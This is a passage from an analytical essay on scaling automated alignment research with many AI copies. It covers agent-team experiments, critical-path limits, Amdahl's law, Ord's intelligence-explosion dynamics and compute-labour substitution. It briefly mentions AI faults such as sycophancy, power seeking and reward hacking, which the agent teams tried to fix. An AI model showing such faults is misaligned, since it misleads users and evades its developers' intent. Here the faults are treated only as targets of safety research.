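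Another conjecture is that variety helps only while the agents keep working on different ideas. In April, the assigned directions kept them apart. In August, each agent had to try its human idea properly but could then switch to anything that worked better, and a leaderboard showed all five agents what was currently winning. If the conjecture is right, the August result means that a varied start is of little use when the agents soon converge, and it would not be evidence about a team that stays varied.

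The guidance also differed, with vague directions in April and detailed human proposals in August that specified data and training objectives. In the April development trials, agents did much worse with specific ideas than with vague directions. But Claude wrote those specific ideas, so the result may not apply to proposals by experienced researchers.

How much agents lose by crowding into a familiar approach may depend mostly on the problem. Existing methods for weak-to-strong supervision mostly scored around 0.2, so a team that stayed close to them had little to gain. Published research on sycophancy and jailbreaks already contains methods that work fairly well, so agents may lose little by staying close to those. The August agents all read the same survey of this research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one earlier paper in training the model on its own non-sycophantic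 answers.

In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let the agents train a method only if another model judged it surprising. With this rule, the team working on sycophancy closed 34% of the headroom instead of 23%, and the team working on power seeking closed 41%, the same as without it. But in open-ended audits, where another AI model invents scenarios to provoke the fault, the surprising method was worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking. With one run per fault, this is only a hint that teams can miss good methods by staying close to the literature.

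The August study also reports that diversity did not track results across the ten faults, since scores kept rising while diversity stayed level or fell slightly. This is weak evidence against diversity, because each score is the best so far and cannot fall even if diversity does. Comparing the teams is no more informative, because some faults are harder to fix than others. The teams working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end and closed 57%, 40% and 96% of the headroom, while the other seven closed between 26% and 82%.

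Two studies of agents that speed up computer code give some support to dividing the work. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), parallel agents repeatedly built the same feature unless an "advisor" agent assigned them distinct experiments. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that worked independently, agents that shared their experience, and agents that shared it and also had specialised roles. The agents with specialised roles produced the fastest code on all seven combinations of task and model that allowed a comparison. Their code ran in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than code from sharing alone, and in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from independent work. These ranges imply that sharing without roles produced slower code than independent work in at least one case.

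### No measured curve for alignment research

Neither Anthropic study varies the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. Both April teams had nine agents, and the main August teams had five. Chen and colleagues also ran teams of eight and twelve, but the teams of eight worked towards a single benchmark, and the teams of twelve worked on much larger models with more machines and a different score. The studies show that parallel teams can make progress on alignment problems, but not how progress changes with the number of agents. Trammell's proposed test with growing teams would measure this.

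In the August runs, the score grew more slowly as teams tried more methods. On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. If extra agents only tried more methods of the same kind, four times as many methods would raise the score by about 25%. A larger team might still reach a given score sooner, but how much sooner depends on how much its later methods build on earlier results.

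### Controlled comparisons outside alignment

Studies of other kinds of research have varied team size. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of different sizes on 30 machine-learning competitions. (An earlier section used its formula for the trade-off between agents and time.) A team's score is its average position on the human leaderboard, where 100 means first place in every competition.

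| Team | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents that do not build on one another's work | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents achieved in three hours what one agent achieved in 24, so four times the agents gave about eight times the speed, more than the proportional claim predicts. The standard errors are three to four points, so the true speed-up could be quite different. But a plausible reason for such a gain is that a single agent can get stuck improving its first decent solution, while several agents start from different ones.

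Doubling again from four agents to eight helped much less. Eight agents were three points ahead after three hours, which is within the margin of error, and there was practically no difference after 24 or 72 hours. The fitted formula also shows diminishing returns. According to it, a developer with one agent would need about seven to cut a 24-hour project to 2.7 hours, while a developer who already had eight would need about 330 for the same reduction. The estimate of 330 goes far beyond the data, which stop at eight agents.

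In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' experiment, eight agents that did not build on one another's solutions ended up little better than one agent after 72 hours, and about 11 points behind eight agents that did. This makes it more plausible that the forum helped in the August alignment study, although agents shared their work differently there. In the Hambardzumyan experiment, each agent had its own GPU, so larger teams had more hardware as well as more labour.

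*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* tested up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, ranging from formal proofs to faster GPU code. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The study compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten, each with its own forum. On four of the tasks, it also tested one team of 100 with a single forum. The ten small teams beat the 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average over all 12. They also beat the large team on all four tasks, by between 8% and 30%.

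The bell-curve arithmetic used earlier explains most of this. The best of ten attempts should score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Working together raised the average by more than having fewer attempts reduced the gain from picking the best. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best.

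In the study, a single team's average score fell on all four tasks when it grew from 64 agents to 100, probably because agents who see one another's results converge on one solution. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The study ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so better software might change the size at which a team becomes too big.

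For a developer with a thousand AI copies working on alignment, this evidence favours many small, separate teams over one large one. The developer would then need a trustworthy score to pick the best team's result, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such scores to be the main bottleneck for automated alignment research.

Both studies also compared adding agents with running one agent for longer. On the network task, doubling one agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points. In the machine-learning competitions, eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9 and one agent working for 24 hours scored 56.8, a difference within the margin of error. The gap grew to 7.5 points when both had used 144 GPU-hours. On these tasks, small teams working in parallel did at least as well per agent-hour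 as one agent working longer, and they finished much sooner.

*Stateless Language Agents* compared groups of agents of different sizes on the same total budget. The larger groups were well behind the smallest one after a quarter of the budget but had almost caught up by the end. A developer who stopped early would have concluded that the extra agents were a waste.

All of these tasks let agents try many solutions and keep the best. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) included other kinds of task. They compared single agents with four types of team on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, the best type of team did 9.2% better. On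 a planning game in which each step depends on the ones before it, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was little left to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. These tendencies have many exceptions, since Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance.

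Studies differ on whether a manager helps a team. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with a coordinator did best on financial analysis and let fewer individual mistakes through to the final answer. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* found that replacing the forum with a manager made teams worse on all three tasks compared, and that they also did worse than separate agents. The tasks may explain the difference. A financial report has parts that somebody must assemble, whereas agents trying to improve the same program learn mostly from one another's attempts, which they could not see under the manager.

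The losses on the planning game were partly due to the fixed compute budget. Each team member had less computing power than the single agent and used some of it on messages. A developer who adds copies and gives each one a full budget could avoid these losses, but the extra copies would still have little to do while they waited for the previous step to finish. The two Anthropic experiments hardly tested the effect of such waiting, because an agent could start on a new training method before the others finished theirs.

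## Steps that must follow one another

A project takes at least as long as its critical path, no matter how many copies work on it. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Computer scientists worked out what this implies for programs that run on many processors at once, and their results also apply to research if copies take the place of processors.

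### The longest chain sets the shortest time

Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, describes a program as a network of steps, with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. The work W is the total length of all the steps, which is also how long a single worker would take. The depth D is the length of the longest chain (Westrick calls it the span). With N workers, the running time T lies between two bounds:

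max(W/N, D) ≤ T ≤ W/N + D

The lower bound holds because N workers can at best divide the work evenly, and the work can't be finished before its longest chain is. The upper bound holds if no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start. All N workers can be busy at once for at most W/N in total, since by then they have done all the work. Whenever a worker is idle, the others must be working on every step that is ready, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most D in total.

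Suppose a project contains 100 days of work for one copy, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 10 days. Ten copies need between 10 and 20 days, and a hundred copies need between 10 and 11. A thousand copies still need at least 10 days. The speed-up can never exceed the total work divided by the length of the longest chain (W/D), which is 10 here.

A homework handout, *Theory of Performance Engineering*, gives a slightly tighter upper bound, (W − D)/N + D, which is Amdahl's law in another form. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument behind the law in 1967:

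speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of a single worker's time that N workers can divide among themselves, and 1 − p is the rest. Setting 1 − p equal to D/W gives the handout's bound. For a research project, 1 − p is therefore the share of the total work that lies on the longest chain, which is 10% in the example.

| Share of the work that copies can divide (p) | Speed-up from 10 copies | Speed-up from 100 copies | Speed-up from 1,000 copies | Limit |
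|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A small team's speed-up is a poor guide to p, the fraction of the work that can be done in parallel. Ten copies get almost the same speed-up whether p is 0.99 or 0.999, but a thousand copies get more than five times as much at 0.999 as at 0.99. The Anthropic experiments used teams of five or nine agents, too few to tell which value is correct.

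Amdahl's law is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that all other work stops during the part that can't be divided. In practice, some of it can usually continue. For ten copies in the example, the law gives 19 days, but a lucky arrangement of the steps would allow 10. The law also assumes a project of fixed size. A developer with a thousand copies would probably attempt more, and in ten days the copies could do up to 10,000 days of work alongside the same chain. The developer might test a fix on many more models, which would make the answer more reliable but wouldn't produce it any sooner.

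Few developers will know D when they start. Westrick's network records steps that a program has already executed, but in research the early results determine which steps come later. Developers can see the chain only at the end, and even then they may have missed a shorter route.

Timing two teams of different sizes can narrow down D. In the handout's exercise, a program takes 100 seconds on 4 processors and 10 seconds on 64. The bounds imply that its longest chain takes between 3.8 and 10 seconds, and that the greatest possible speed-up over one processor is between 37 and 105. Trammell's proposed test with growing teams of agents could produce a similar estimate for a research problem, as long as every team had to do much the same work.

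### Soares's 25-year chunks

In 2022 Soares proposed a toy model in which alignment research has a very long critical path. Aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at all kinds of intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year chunks. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks, and adding people does not speed up any of them.

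In Westrick's terms, W is 1,000 and D is 25, so the greatest possible speed-up is 40. Forty people are enough to reach it. Four of them take one long chunk each, and the other 36 work through the 180 short chunks, five apiece. They finish in 25 years, and a forty-first person would not bring the date forward at all. (Soares thought it more realistic that the short chunks would occupy 1,800 people for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. This waste doesn't change the 25 years.)

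Soares used the model to argue against colleagues who defended work that advanced both alignment and capabilities. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the long chunks, even if the project also completes all 900 years of the divisible research.

He expects the long chunks to be theoretical. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which seems to have needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation, because researchers build on slightly wrong concepts until their students know enough to see the problem and are young enough to look at it afresh. If alignment needs three such generational changes, five years will not be enough however many people join. He puts observing how AI systems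 behave at the other extreme, because many people could do it in parallel, and much of current alignment research somewhere in between.

Soares made up the sizes of the chunks, and his conclusion depends on them. If the longest chunk took five years, like all the others, 200 people could finish all 1,000 person-years of work in five years. He acknowledges that real research is more complicated, and says that 25 years feels fast to him for this kind of rethinking. But nobody has measured how long any chain in alignment theory is.

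Soares's examples also come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where long solitary efforts are unusually common. Engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it did during wartime. A defender of Soares could reply that engineers need a well-specified problem to divide up, and that alignment doesn't have one yet. But even his theoretical examples involved some division of labour. Einstein relied on the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for the geometry he needed, and members of Grothendieck's seminar wrote up and extended his ideas. Such help may have reduced the number of steps that had to be done in sequence, without eliminating them.

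Perhaps nobody needs a complete theory. If developers can make present systems safe enough to help align the next ones, they might keep each new generation aligned with practical methods alone. Each step would still have to wait for the one before, but might take much less than 25 years.

The need for new generations may matter less for AI copies. A developer can start a fresh copy in seconds, and it has no career invested in the old concepts. But the copy has the same training as its predecessors, so it may well have the same blind spots. Training a model with different blind spots takes much longer than starting a copy.

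Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, starts from a similar worry about serial time and concludes that alignment research should be parallelized more. He argues that existing teams may not have enough years left, so the field should pursue more plans, with different ways of failing. One of these plans may also prove faster. Suppose that every plan eventually works and is equally likely to take any length of time from 5 to 45 years. A single plan takes 25 years on average, the fastest of ten about 8.6, and the fastest of a hundred about 5.4. The gain is smaller if most plans never work.

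### What faster copies change

Adding copies does not shorten the 25 years, but making each copy faster does. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person could finish 25 years of pure thought in 2.5 years.

If a fifth of each chunk is spent waiting for something that faster thinking cannot speed up, the saving is much smaller. At ten times human speed, the 20 years of thought shrink to two but the five years of waiting remain, so the chunk takes seven years. At a hundred times human speed, it takes 5.2 years. This is Amdahl's law again, with speed in place of the number of copies and p equal to 0.8.

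Forecasts of automated research often multiply the number of copies by their speed. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast. Forethought describes this as a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour for capabilities research. Only the extra speed would shorten one of Soares's long chunks. Thinking 30 times as fast would cut 25 years of pure thought to ten months, whereas 900 copies at human speed would supply the same labour and still take 25 years.

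A developer may have some choice between running more copies and running faster ones. The thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes AI researchers as good as the best humans. Each can run at 50 times human speed on about ten H100s (widely used data-centre chips), or at human speed on a fifth of an H100. Fifty slow copies therefore need as many chips as one fast copy, but the fast copy is far better for a long chain of thought. Slow copies would probably need fewer chips than the thought experiment assumes, because it leaves out the efficiency gained by running a model slowly.

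Having many copies also doesn't guarantee that each one thinks quickly. Suppose that a copy produces 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, and that matching one second of a researcher's work takes 100 tokens. A developer who can produce 20 million tokens a second would then have the labour of 200,000 people, but each copy would work at half the speed of a person. Because a copy can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, it would still get through about 2.1 times as much as one person each week. At that rate, a chunk of work that takes a person 25 years would take a copy about 12.

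### Where the waiting comes from

Serial time in AI research has several sources, which respond to different remedies.

| What takes the time | Effect of more copies | Effect of faster copies | Effect of better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line of thought | Little, unless helpers can take over parts of it | Shortens it in proportion | None, except by making copies faster |
| A training run | None | None | Shortens it, down to some minimum |
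| A series of experiments, each designed from the last result | More experiments at each stage | Shortens the thinking between stages | Shortens the experiments |

A training run takes time because it changes a model's weights in many small steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. More chips can make each step faster or let it use more examples, but the steps must still run in order.

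When experiments build on one another, the number of rounds is the useful measure. A round means designing some experiments, running them and learning enough from the results to design the next ones. Six months, or about 180 days, allows 90 two-day rounds or about 13 two-week rounds. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper presented in 2026, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper disputes the claim behind this forecast that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous.

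More copies allow more experiments in each research cycle, but they do not add cycles. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes a system that runs many experiments per cycle. Two AI agents worked in parallel and completed 819 and 864 cycles. In each cycle, an agent looked at a leaderboard and recent attempts, then proposed three to five configurations of a machine-learning model. Software expanded the promising ones into variants, producing an average of about 25 candidates per cycle. More machines would have let the system try 250 candidates per cycle, but the agents would have had no more chances to learn from a result and change course.

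Rounds can take much longer than the training inside them. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a single agent worked on AI model design for about ten weeks and submitted about 150 jobs to a shared cluster. The median run took about two and a half hours. At that length, 150 consecutive runs would take only about 16 of the 70 days. Some runs were presumably much longer, and time may also have gone to the agent's thinking or to jobs waiting in the queue. At the same pace, the agent would submit about 385 jobs in 180 days, so it could complete at most that many experiments that each depend on the one before.

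For a rough comparison of adding copies with shortening rounds, suppose that each round keeps its best attempt, that the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, and that the gains from successive rounds add up. As an earlier section noted, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is 3.2 above. Going from ten copies to a thousand would therefore roughly double the progress made in 180 days. Keeping ten copies but cutting each round from two weeks to two days would multiply progress by seven. Adding copies helps more if a few attempts are vastly better than the rest. With the Pareto distribution used earlier, going from ten copies to a thousand would increase progress about tenfold.

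Sometimes running more copies in each round also reduces the number of rounds needed. Suppose a developer wants to find, among 1,000 possible strengths of a training penalty, the weakest one that stops a model from flattering users. A single copy can test the middle value, discard half the range and repeat, which takes ten rounds. Nine copies can test nine evenly spaced values at once and cut the range to a tenth each time, which takes three rounds. With 999 copies, one round is enough, but going from three rounds to one requires over a hundred times as many copies, whereas going from ten to three requires only nine times as many.

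*W&D* (2026) reports a similar effect for AI agents that search for information to answer hard questions. Agents that ran several searches at once needed fewer successive turns, took less time and gave better answers. The best schedule began with many searches at once and ran fewer at a time later. Searches are easy to run in parallel because one often does not depend on another, whereas the training experiments in a long project may depend on each other at every step.

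Working in a team can add serial steps. When agents debate, each round must wait for the one before. Kim and colleagues count n times as many model calls for agents debating over n rounds as for agents working separately. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared ways of organising agents under fixed time budgets and found a trade-off between reliable operation and deliberation. Parallel subagents were best suited to broad, shallow searches with little time.

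### What complexity theory proves about sequential problems

Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that some problems can only be solved through a long chain of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning and illustrates it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a person can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra people help little even if the total amount of work is the same.

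They define the difference in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. A problem is parallel if some circuit can solve it with width growing no faster than a power of the input size N and depth growing no faster than a power of log N. Otherwise, it is inherently serial. Making a circuit exponentially wider can often make it shallower, just as 1,023 experiments could replace a chain of ten in an earlier example, but the required width soon becomes impractical.

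Rule 110 is a clear example. It updates a row of cells, each on or off, using eight simple rules that set a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There is probably no general way to predict a cell a million rows later that is much faster than computing the rows in order. This conclusion assumes that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps cannot be solved efficiently in parallel, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

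Liu and colleagues prove two new results. The first is about diffusion models, which generate images and other data by repeatedly removing noise. Under the theorem's conditions, a diffusion model whose network has a fixed depth cannot solve an inherently serial problem, even with infinitely many rounds of noise removal. The second is that in certain decision problems they construct, choosing even approximately the best action is inherently serial. Their hypothesis, that serial computation is essential for many important machine learning tasks, including mathematical reasoning, is much broader than these results.

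This does not show that alignment is inherently serial. The definition applies to families of precisely stated questions whose inputs can grow without limit, and nobody has stated alignment in that form. The definition also concerns the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice or give a good enough approximate answer. For some even harder problems, the main difficulty is an enormous search rather than a long chain of steps, and many copies can divide up a search.

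Complexity theory also counts elementary operations, and a processor can do about a billion of these a second. A computation might need a billion steps in strict order and still finish in a second. Whether a research project takes months depends on how long its steps last, which the theory doesn't measure.

Liu and colleagues collect more direct evidence on whether copies can share a line of thought. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning outperformed a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. This supports Soares's view that some thinking is hard to divide, but the chains lasted minutes, not years, and voting is a very crude way for copies to work together.

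Liu and colleagues also suggest replacing a serial problem with a coarser one that needs fewer steps. For example, checking whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. Similarly, an alignment researcher might settle for showing that a model is safe enough for one kind of use, without fully explaining how it forms its goals. This could take far less time, but the result would not cover other uses.

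### Ord's generation time

Capabilities research also has a serial chain, in which each AI system helps build the next. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this process in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), where he calls the time one cycle takes the "generation time".

Many economic models, including those built on Jones's equation, treat AI progress as continuous, as though each tiny improvement at once sped up the search for the next. Some of them predict that capability A would approach a vertical asymptote, meaning that it would pass every finite level before some fixed date. The usual simplified equation is

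dA/dt = k A^r

where k and r are constants. It has an asymptote whenever r is greater than 1.

Ord objects that a new model improves research only once it exists, so he counts progress in rounds, each of which produces a new model. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to the system's capability, so capability is still finite on that date, and the curve of capability over time has no vertical asymptote.

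Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose each trip takes a month and squares the system's capability, A, which starts at 2. After five months A is about 4.3 billion. Its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but A is finite at every date.

For a true asymptote, infinitely many trips must fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

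- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- A_n grows without bound as n increases.

In a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the nth step took 1/n years instead, the steps would still keep getting shorter, but their total time would be infinite, and speed would stay finite at every date, however much each step increased it.

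Ord doubts that developers can push the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Designing better pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He thinks it plausible that once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress would become exponential at a very fast rate and later level off.

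He does not claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible or harmless, and he warns that self-improving AI would probably speed up risky developments more than safety work. His argument rules out only the most extreme mathematical case, infinite capability, which even proponents of models with an asymptote do not generally expect AI to reach.

The generation time also affects how much work alignment researchers can do on each system before the next one arrives. If a developer produces a new system every 60 days, researchers have time for 30 two-day rounds of work on each, but only five if the interval falls to ten days. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

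### Ways to shorten the path

As in the ten-experiment project, a developer with spare copies can start follow-up experiments before the earlier results arrive. Covering both possible results at each of k steps takes 2^k − 1 experiments, so seven machines can cover three steps in one round and 1,023 can cover ten. With two-week rounds, 1,023 machines would raise the number of dependent steps in 180 days from 13 to about 130. Each additional step per round would roughly double the number of machines needed.

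Running successive experiments at the same time takes far fewer machines if the copies can predict the results well. Suppose they guess each result correctly 90% of the time. Ten machines can then run ten successive experiments at once, each designed on the assumption that all the earlier guesses are right. On average, the first 6.5 experiments are useful, whereas using the ten machines to cover every possible result would gain little more than three steps. But researchers learn less from an experiment whose result is this predictable, and the guesses will be less accurate for results that would change their minds. If the guesses are right only half the time, a single chain of guessed experiments gives at most two useful steps per round on average, however long the chain is.

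A team can also work faster if it doesn't wait for its slowest experiment. *AIRA_2* identifies such waiting as one of the main obstacles for research agents. When an agent runs one experiment at a time on a single GPU, its search stalls until each compute-intensive run ends. Agents waste less time if they can design new experiments from the results they already have, although some of their choices will rest on incomplete information.

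Smaller models can shorten the experiments themselves. If small-scale tests cut a round from two weeks to two days, 180 days allow 90 rounds instead of 13. The developer still has to check that the results hold for a larger model, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment a method that worked on small models gave no clear gain on a production model. If a two-week full-size test follows every ten small rounds, there is time for about 50 small rounds and five full-size tests. The copies could keep working with small models during each test and complete all 90 rounds, but they might spend two weeks building on an idea that fails the test.

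An accurate simulator of experiments, like the one in Epoch AI's robot factory example, could remove some of the waiting. The equivalent for alignment would be a tool that predicts how a model will behave after a given kind of training, without running that training. Researchers could use it to discard bad ideas and run real experiments only on the rest. The tool would need testing against real results, and it would be least reliable for models unlike any that researchers have already trained, which matter most for alignment.

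A long chain of reasoning is harder to shorten, but one copy could work on the central problem while others search the literature, check proofs and look for counterexamples. If these tasks would otherwise take up half of the first copy's time, handing them off could make the work up to twice as fast. Any further speedup would require a faster copy or a better idea, not more helpers.

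## When experiment compute stays fixed

Even if copies avoid duplication and never wait for one another's results, they can run short of machines to test their ideas on. In the ten-experiment project with a single machine, training takes half the time, so extra labour alone could at most double the pace.

A research team with plenty of thinking time and few machines can learn more from each hour of computing by planning runs more carefully, trying ideas on smaller models first, or stopping runs that are clearly failing. If a developer multiplies its AI copies without adding chips for experiments, the speed-up depends on how far the extra thinking can substitute for compute.

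### A formula for two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, such as workers and machinery in a factory. Applied to research, it is

R = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the rate of research progress, E is experiment compute and L is research labour. E and L are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so E, L and R all start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, describes how much compute matters at that starting point. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute and 1% more labour each raise R by about half a percent.

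The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A developer that wants the same progress at the lowest cost will then use about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the developer needs the two in fixed proportion, like lorries and drivers, so a change in prices doesn't affect the mix.

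When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ gets smaller as L grows. With unlimited labour it shrinks to nothing, which leaves R = a^(1/ρ) × E. That is a finite number, and only more compute can raise it. When σ is 1 or more, R grows without limit as labour does. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes E^a × L^(1−a).)

The single-machine project corresponds to ρ = −1 and σ = 0.5. Each experiment takes 0.5/L + 0.5/E days, and R is 1 divided by that time. The table gives the speed-up for other values of ρ and σ, with a = 0.5 and E fixed at 1.

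| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

A developer that had only multiplied its labour by ten would struggle to tell these rows apart, but at a thousand times the labour they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The figures don't account for duplicated work, which would lower them further. With λ at 0.5, for example, the speed-up of 10 becomes 3.2.

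The weight a matters almost as much as σ. Budgets offer a way to estimate it, because a company that divides its money sensibly will spend on each input in proportion to what an extra 1% of that input contributes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, which would put a near two-thirds. At a σ of 0.83, a thousand times the labour would then give a speed-up of 4.2 instead of 10, and the cap would fall from 32 to 7.6. This estimate of a is rough, because the training cost also includes compute for the final training run, which is not an experiment.

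### One dataset, two answers

Nobody has measured σ for alignment research. The existing estimates and arguments are about AI research in general, and most are about research that makes AI more capable.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

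They did not try to measure how much research each company produced. Instead they inferred σ from what the companies bought as prices changed. Over the period, a given amount of computation became far cheaper relative to a researcher's pay. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, σ should be high. The equation is

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

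with a separate constant for each company. It gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. With a at 0.5, a thousand times the labour would speed up research about 330-fold without a single new chip.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. A training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a company may have to test its ideas on models close in size to its largest. As the largest models grow, the same chips can run fewer such tests. They therefore replaced E with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs, with a constant factor to reflect how well results carry over from smaller experiments. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable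 from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

A made-up company shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Chips become ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and the company responds by using 100 times as much compute per employee. Its largest training run also grows 100-fold. If we measure raw compute, a tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in use per employee, so σ is 2. If we measure near-frontier experiments, the price has risen tenfold, because each experiment needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The company still buys as many experiments per employee as before, so σ is 0.

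The disagreement therefore depends on whether machine learning researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, which cannot be determined from price data. Whitfill and Wu see merit in both models. The baseline relies on better data. But controlling for the size of training runs changed the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

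The data are also weak, especially for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much. The 2024 figure is itself doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, though it counts any training that did not directly shape a released model as an experiment.

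The headcounts do not separate researchers from operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most of the checks in the paper change the two results little, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the baseline σ from 2.58 to 0.89. That value implies a cap, but with a at 0.5 the cap would be more than 300 times today's speed.

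Whitfill and Wu care about σ because it affects whether an intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware. In their model, if σ is below 1, one happens only if improving the algorithms makes further improvements easier to find, by enough that a human team of constant size would also set one off. They consider that condition implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is at least possible. A year later, they and seven co-authors published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

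### Reasons to doubt a hard limit

The opposite approach is to start from estimates of σ for other industries and consider how AI research differs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes a σ of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would cap AI research at about six times its present speed. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would give caps from about 2 to 100 times the present speed. Forethought argues that σ is probably higher in AI research, though some of its reasons are much stronger than others.

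The estimates come mostly from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Using these estimates to predict the effect of a thousand times the labour extends the formula far beyond anything economists have tested. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of a sixfold cap, but not a reason to expect a higher one.

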